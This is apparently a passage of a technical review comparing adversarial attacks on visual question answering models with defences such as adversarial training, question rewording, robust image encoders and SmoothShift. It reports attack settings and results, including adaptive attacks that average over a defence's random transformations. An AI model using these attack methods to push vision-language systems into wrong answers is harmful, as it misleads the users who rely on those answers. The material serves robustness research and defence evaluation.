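An iterative image attack cut the undefended model's accuracy to between 17% and 30%, depending on the budget. The next table compares the two models under several attacks.

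| Attack | Ordinary training | Tang and colleagues' training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image features, two steps | 30.83% | 44.57% | 13.74 |
| Paraphrased question | 54.03% | 63.18% | 9.15 |
| Both of these | 22.09% | 43.64% | 21.55 |
| Image features, six steps and a larger budget | 18.05% | 22.64% | 4.59 |

Adding the paraphrase to the image attack lowers the ordinary model's accuracy by almost nine more points, but it lowers the accuracy of the model trained on paraphrases by less than one. However, the same translation system produced the training and test paraphrases, and the attacker doesn't search among them for one that causes a wrong answer. An attacker who picks words with BERT-Attack would be harder to defend against.

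The image attacks use the trained model's gradients, so the attacker has full knowledge of the defence. However, the attack in the first row takes only two steps of 0.0625, which can move a feature by at most 0.125, less than half of the budget. The attack in the last row takes six steps of 0.125, enough to reach the edge of its budget of 0.5, and most of the gain disappears. Tang and colleagues didn't combine this stronger attack with paraphrases, so the gain of 21.55 points against both changes was measured only with the weaker image attack.

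### How a short attack overstates robustness

A defence can slow an attack down without protecting any answers in the end. Suppose a model answers ten questions correctly. An attack spoils eight of the answers, after 2, 4, 7, 12, 18, 30, 45 and 80 steps, and can never spoil the other two. Suppose a defence then doubles each of these step counts and does nothing else.

| Steps the evaluator allows | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Apparent gain in points |
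|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 90% | 10 |
| 20 | 50% | 70% | 20 |
| 100 | 20% | 30% | 10 |
| 200 | 20% | 20% | 0 |

An evaluator who stops the search after twenty steps reports a 20-point gain for a defence that gives no protection, and overstates the undefended model's accuracy by 30 points.

Errors of this size occur with real models. In *Towards Adversarially Robust Vision-Language Models*, Bhagwatkar, Nayak and colleagues (2024) attacked a seven-billion-parameter version of LLaVA on VQAv2, using a budget of 8/255. Its accuracy fell from 70.00% on clean images to 57.19% after a single gradient step and 27.07% after 100 steps of PGD, so someone who tested only the one-step method would have called the model fairly robust.

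An evaluation can also mislead if the attacker doesn't know about the defence. A perturbation tuned to one system may fail on a modified version that is just as easy to attack directly.

### What adversarial training costs

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that do well on the worst input within the budget:

minimize over θ the average of max L(θ, x′, q, y), with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the trainer approximates it with an attack. An attack with K steps takes K gradient passes, and updating the parameters takes one more, so adversarial training takes K + 1 passes per example, compared with one in ordinary training. The trainer has to repeat the attack whenever an example comes up again, because the parameters have changed and the old perturbation may no longer be harmful.

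With ten attack steps, each training update takes eleven passes instead of one. Computation grows by less than that, because an attack step takes about as much computation as two forward runs and a training pass about as much as three. The ratio is 23 to 3, or nearly eight.

Tang and colleagues limited the computation by using only two steps. Their method needs four passes to perturb the features for both wordings and five to train on the resulting pairs. Over the whole run, this comes to 65 passes per example instead of 25. They report only four extra minutes per round, presumably because the attack doesn't have to go back through the detector from the features.

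Using a modern dual attack during training would require much more computation. VQAttack takes about 84 passes for a typical question, so each update would need 85 passes instead of one. VQAv2 has about 443,000 training examples. At 21 milliseconds per pass, the speed of PGD in Qian's timings, one round of training would take 2.6 hours normally and about nine days with the attack. Processing examples in batches would shorten both times, but the ratio would stay the same.

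A search found no work from 2025 or 2026 that trains a VQA model on perturbed pairs of image and question. Recent adversarial training in this field perturbs only the image.

### Rewording the question

Because training takes so much compute, Bhagwatkar and colleagues tried a defence that changes only the prompt. They perturbed the images for the original questions using APGD, the version of PGD that adapts its step size, with a perturbation budget of 8/255. A language model then rewrote each question before LLaVA received it.

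| Question given to LLaVA-7B | Clean images | PGD, 100 steps | APGD, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.00% | 27.07% | 26.73% |
| Rephrased | 68.30% | 58.03% | 48.84% |
| Rewritten after "the image could be perturbed" | 69.78% | 58.81% | 49.95% |
| Rewritten after "the image will be perturbed" | 69.99% | 58.82% | 50.68% |
| Made longer | 57.14% | 48.54% | 42.24% |

Rewriting the question recovers more than 20 points under either attack and takes one call to a text model with seven billion parameters. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute part of this gain to the warning about tampering. But in the VQA test, the published instructions include the warning in the prompt for the model that rewrites the question, and it may never reach LLaVA. In their captioning test, LLaVA did receive the warning, which raised its score under APGD from 12.54 to 91.46, but a meaningless string of characters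 at the start of the prompt raised it to 94.61. The benefit seems to come from changing the prompt, regardless of what the new words mean.

That would make sense if the perturbation works well only with the question the attacker expected. The attack ran for 100 steps, which is reasonably long, but the attacker didn't know that the question would change. On the larger LLaVA-13B, one rewritten prompt left accuracy higher under APGD (63.2%) than under the usually weaker PGD (61.29%), which suggests that neither attack was aimed at the system being tested.

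An attacker who expects the question to be reworded can compute a perturbation that doesn't depend on the question, as in QAVA and Doubly-UAP. Rewording would probably do little against such an attack.

*PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) extended the idea and tested it more thoroughly. A language model writes five paraphrases of the question and splits each into three simpler questions. The vision-language model answers all fifteen. The language model then combines each group of three answers into one, and the five combined answers go to a vote. On VQAv2 with LLaVA-1.5-7B, this raised accuracy under PGD with a budget of 2/255 from 44.5% to 75.4%, and accuracy on clean images from 86.2% to 87.1%.

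They also ran attacks that take the defence into account by averaging the loss over several random paraphrases or decompositions. The strongest left accuracy at 70%. The attack that averaged over both matches the real defence most closely and should have been the most damaging, but it left accuracy at 74%. The search may have stopped too early or used too few random samples. Even simple JPEG compression, used alone, raised accuracy under plain PGD to 68%, so that attack seems easy to disrupt.

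In a timing test on image classification with LLaVA-1.5-13B, the full method took 15.5 seconds per image, compared with 4.5 seconds for the model alone. The fastest variant, a vote over five paraphrases, took 5.5 seconds. In a separate VQA test on the 7B model, it raised accuracy under attack from 47.2% to 58.4%.

### Background knowledge for models that explain their answers

Some VQA models return a short explanation with each answer. Yeh, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked such models in *Adversarial Attacks on VQA-NLE*, using BERT-Attack to replace words in the question. They required a similarity of at least 0.8, looser than VLAttack's 0.95. In one example, "Is this at an event?" becomes "Is this at an invitational?". The model's answer changes to "no", with the explanation that there are no people in the picture, although there are.

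Yeh and colleagues defend the model by adding a sentence of background knowledge, written by GPT-4o, to the question. In the example, the sentence states that events are organized gatherings of people for specific purposes, and the model then answers "yes" because people are dressed up. They fine-tune the model on questions with such sentences until its accuracy returns to the original level, and report that its explanations under attack become more consistent. The defence requires this fine-tuning and one call to GPT-4o for every question.

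The sentence in the example explains "event", a word the attacker had removed. When discussing the method's limits, Yeh and colleagues also say that knowledge taken from the original question about a dress helps with the altered question about a gown. The defender therefore seems to have had the original question, which a deployed system would not have. Knowledge generated from the altered question might explain "invitational" just as well, but the examples don't show that.

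The attacker did not target the improved model either. Yeh and colleagues also attacked images by removing objects not needed for the answer, but they tested the defence only on altered questions.

### Tougher image encoders

For large vision-language models, most adversarial training since 2023 has covered only the image encoder. The trainer takes the public CLIP encoder, fine-tunes it on perturbed images and puts it back into LLaVA, without retraining the language model. This works only if the new encoder's output stays close to what the language model expects. FARE, a method from 2024, therefore lowers

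‖F₀(x) − F(x′)‖²

where F₀ is the original encoder and F the new one. The perturbed image should produce nearly the same vector as the clean image did before.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a second loss. It requires the perturbed image's vector to be closer to its own caption than to the most similar caption of another image, by a margin of 0.2 in cosine similarity. If the two similarities are 0.30 and 0.25, they differ by only 0.05, so training keeps pushing them apart. "Dual" refers to the two losses. The method, DAFT, perturbs only images, with ten PGD steps and a budget of 4/255.

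They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with several encoders, all fine-tuned on COCO. TeCoA is an older method that trains on category labels.

| Image encoder | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.7% | 7.7% | 1.5% | 45.3% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA | 61.4% | 38.3% | 30.7% | 17.0% | 6.2% |
| FARE | 67.6% | 40.2% | 33.0% | 26.4% | 9.4% |
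| DAFT | 66.7% | 41.4% | 34.5% | 25.2% | 8.7% |

DAFT raises accuracy under attack on VQAv2 by 33 points at 4/255, but lowers clean accuracy by ten. The trade-off is much worse on TextVQA, where clean accuracy falls by 20 points and accuracy under attack rises by less than nine. These encoders probably lose some of the fine detail needed to read text. DAFT leads FARE by about one point on VQAv2, but each figure has a margin of error of around three points because the test used 1,000 questions.

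The attack seems long enough to be a serious test. It runs 100 steps of APGD at half precision, then another 100 at full precision on the questions where the first 100 failed. According to one figure's caption, its example images were computed on the original LLaVA and then shown to the defended versions, which would be an easier test for the defences. But DAFT loses 25 points at 2/255, so the attack in the main tests probably used the defended model's gradients.

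Training took 162 seconds per batch of 64 images for DAFT and 159 for FARE, according to the paper. With eleven passes per image, that is 0.23 seconds per pass, about ten times as long as a PGD step through the larger model in Qian's timings. The unit may be wrong, but the ratio between the two methods shows that the caption loss adds almost no training time. After training, the new encoder takes no longer than the old one to answer a question.

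Other defences train more of the model. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a CLIP model from scratch on perturbed images at web scale, then used perturbed images again when teaching LLaVA to follow instructions. They report about 20% better robustness on VQA than earlier defences. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik (2026) started with encoders that had undergone large-scale adversarial training and trained the whole vision-language model around them. This raised VQA accuracy under strong image attacks by an average of 11.7% over swapping the encoder alone. Pre-training from scratch takes far more compute than fine-tuning an existing encoder, but others can reuse the resulting model.

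Adding a second ordinary encoder doesn't give the same protection. Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked a model that combines CLIP with another encoder, DINOv2, and perturbed only the picture that DINOv2 received. Accuracy on VQAv2 still fell from 74.35% to 30.29%.

Even robustness gained through training weakens as the perturbation budget grows. Chen and colleagues, who developed SmoothShift, tested R-LLaVA-G, a robust version of LLaVA, on VQAv2. Its accuracy was 50.0% at a budget of 4/255 but only 26.2% at 16/255, the budget used by VLAttack and VQAttack. The undefended model's accuracy at 16/255 was 17.3%. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*, a 2026 overview, similarly warns that defences of this kind may not hold against all types of attack.

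### SmoothShift

SmoothShift leaves the model unchanged and alters the image before the model answers. It evens out small differences between neighbouring pixels, then shifts, rotates or rescales the picture slightly. It picks the operations and their settings at random for each image.

The shift works because the encoder divides the picture into patches, each 14 pixels wide in LLaVA-1.5, and multiplies every pixel by a weight that depends on its position in the patch. Suppose a simplified patch has four pixels with weights 0.5, 0.4, −0.3 and −0.2. The most harmful perturbation follows the signs of the weights, +1, +1, −1 and −1, and changes the weighted sum by 1.4. If the same pattern repeats across the picture and the perturbed picture moves one pixel to the right, the patch receives −1, +1, +1 and −1, and the sum changes by only −0.2. Moving the picture by four pixels, a whole patch, would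 restore the change of 1.4.

Chen and colleagues found this effect in real models. Small shifts greatly weakened the attacks, but shifts of 14 or 28 pixels on LLaVA-1.5 helped much less. At 4/255 on TextVQA, the geometric changes alone raised accuracy from 10.92% to 40.38%, smoothing alone to 29.22%, and both together to 42.42%.

The table shows accuracy without and with SmoothShift. The attack is APGD, with up to five rounds of 100 steps and a budget of 4/255.

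| Model and dataset | Clean, without | Clean, with | Attacked, without | Attacked, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, VQAv2 | 76.40% | 75.71% | 30.34% | 69.78% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, TextVQA | 48.61% | 45.78% | 10.92% | 42.42% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, VQAv2 | 80.44% | 79.07% | 14.58% | 73.56% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, TextVQA | 71.10% | 66.88% | 4.36% | 56.16% |
| InternVL3.5-4B, VQAv2 | 75.82% | 74.82% | 34.14% | 71.72% |
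| InternVL3.5-4B, TextVQA | 76.47% | 74.89% | 18.28% | 67.20% |

These are large gains for very little computation, since the model still runs only once per question. They hold up fairly well on LLaVA at 16/255, where the defended model scored 61.26% on VQAv2 and 34.32% on TextVQA.

The attacker ran a long attack on the undefended model, without knowing that the defence would move the image. Chen and colleagues therefore ran a second test on TextVQA, in which the attacker computes gradients through the smoothing and the geometric changes and averages the loss over several random settings. One smoothing operation involves a yes-or-no choice, for which the attacker uses an approximate gradient. This attack partly overcame the defence. Accuracy stayed above that of the undefended model at both 2/255 and 4/255, but it generally kept falling as the attacker averaged over more settings. Averaging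 over more than the twenty settings they tried might lower it further, so the result is best read as an upper limit on SmoothShift's accuracy against an informed attacker.

### One model, three measurements

The undefended LLaVA-1.5-7B appears in several of these papers, so the attacks themselves can be compared. All three rows use VQAv2 and a budget of 2/255.

| Test | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
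|---|---|---|---|
| Xu, Luo and Liu | PGD | 86.2% | 44.5% |
| Chen and colleagues | APGD, up to five rounds of 100 steps | 76.4% | 36.3% |
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | APGD, up to two rounds of 100 steps | 76.7% | 7.7% |

The papers use different samples of questions, and the higher clean accuracy in the first row suggests easier questions or more lenient scoring. Even so, a gap of almost 37 points is hard to explain without a difference in attack strength. There is a similar gap for FARE, whose accuracy under attack was 70.3% in tests by Xu, Luo and Liu and 40.2% in tests by Wang, Zhang and colleagues, although the two teams used versions trained on different data.

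A large number of steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack. Chen and colleagues allowed more steps than Wang, Zhang and colleagues, yet the undefended model still answered far more questions correctly under their attack. The loss, the numerical precision and the reference answers can matter as much as the number of steps. So comparing PDA's 75.4% and SmoothShift's 71.66% at this budget with DAFT's 41.4% doesn't show that treating the input works better than training.

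### Defences against changes to both inputs

Of these defences, only Tang and colleagues' training method has published results against changes to the image and the question together, and that test used two weak attacks computed separately. PDA, SmoothShift and the robust encoders were tested only on perturbed images, and Yeh and colleagues' remedy only on altered questions. Bhagwatkar and colleagues note that rewording has not been explored as a defence against attacks on both inputs.

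SmoothShift and the robust encoders don't alter the question, so a word changed by an attacker would still reach the language model. In the VLAttack tests, changing only the question with BERT-Attack made between 10% and 21% of correct answers wrong. A defence that repaired every image perfectly would presumably leave most of those errors in place.

Rewording might undo some word changes, since a paraphrase could replace an unusual synonym with a more common word. But PDA generates its paraphrases without using the image, so they could also repeat the attacker's change. If the attacker has changed "event" to "invitational", all fifteen questions may be about an invitational, and the vote would then be between answers that share the same mistake.
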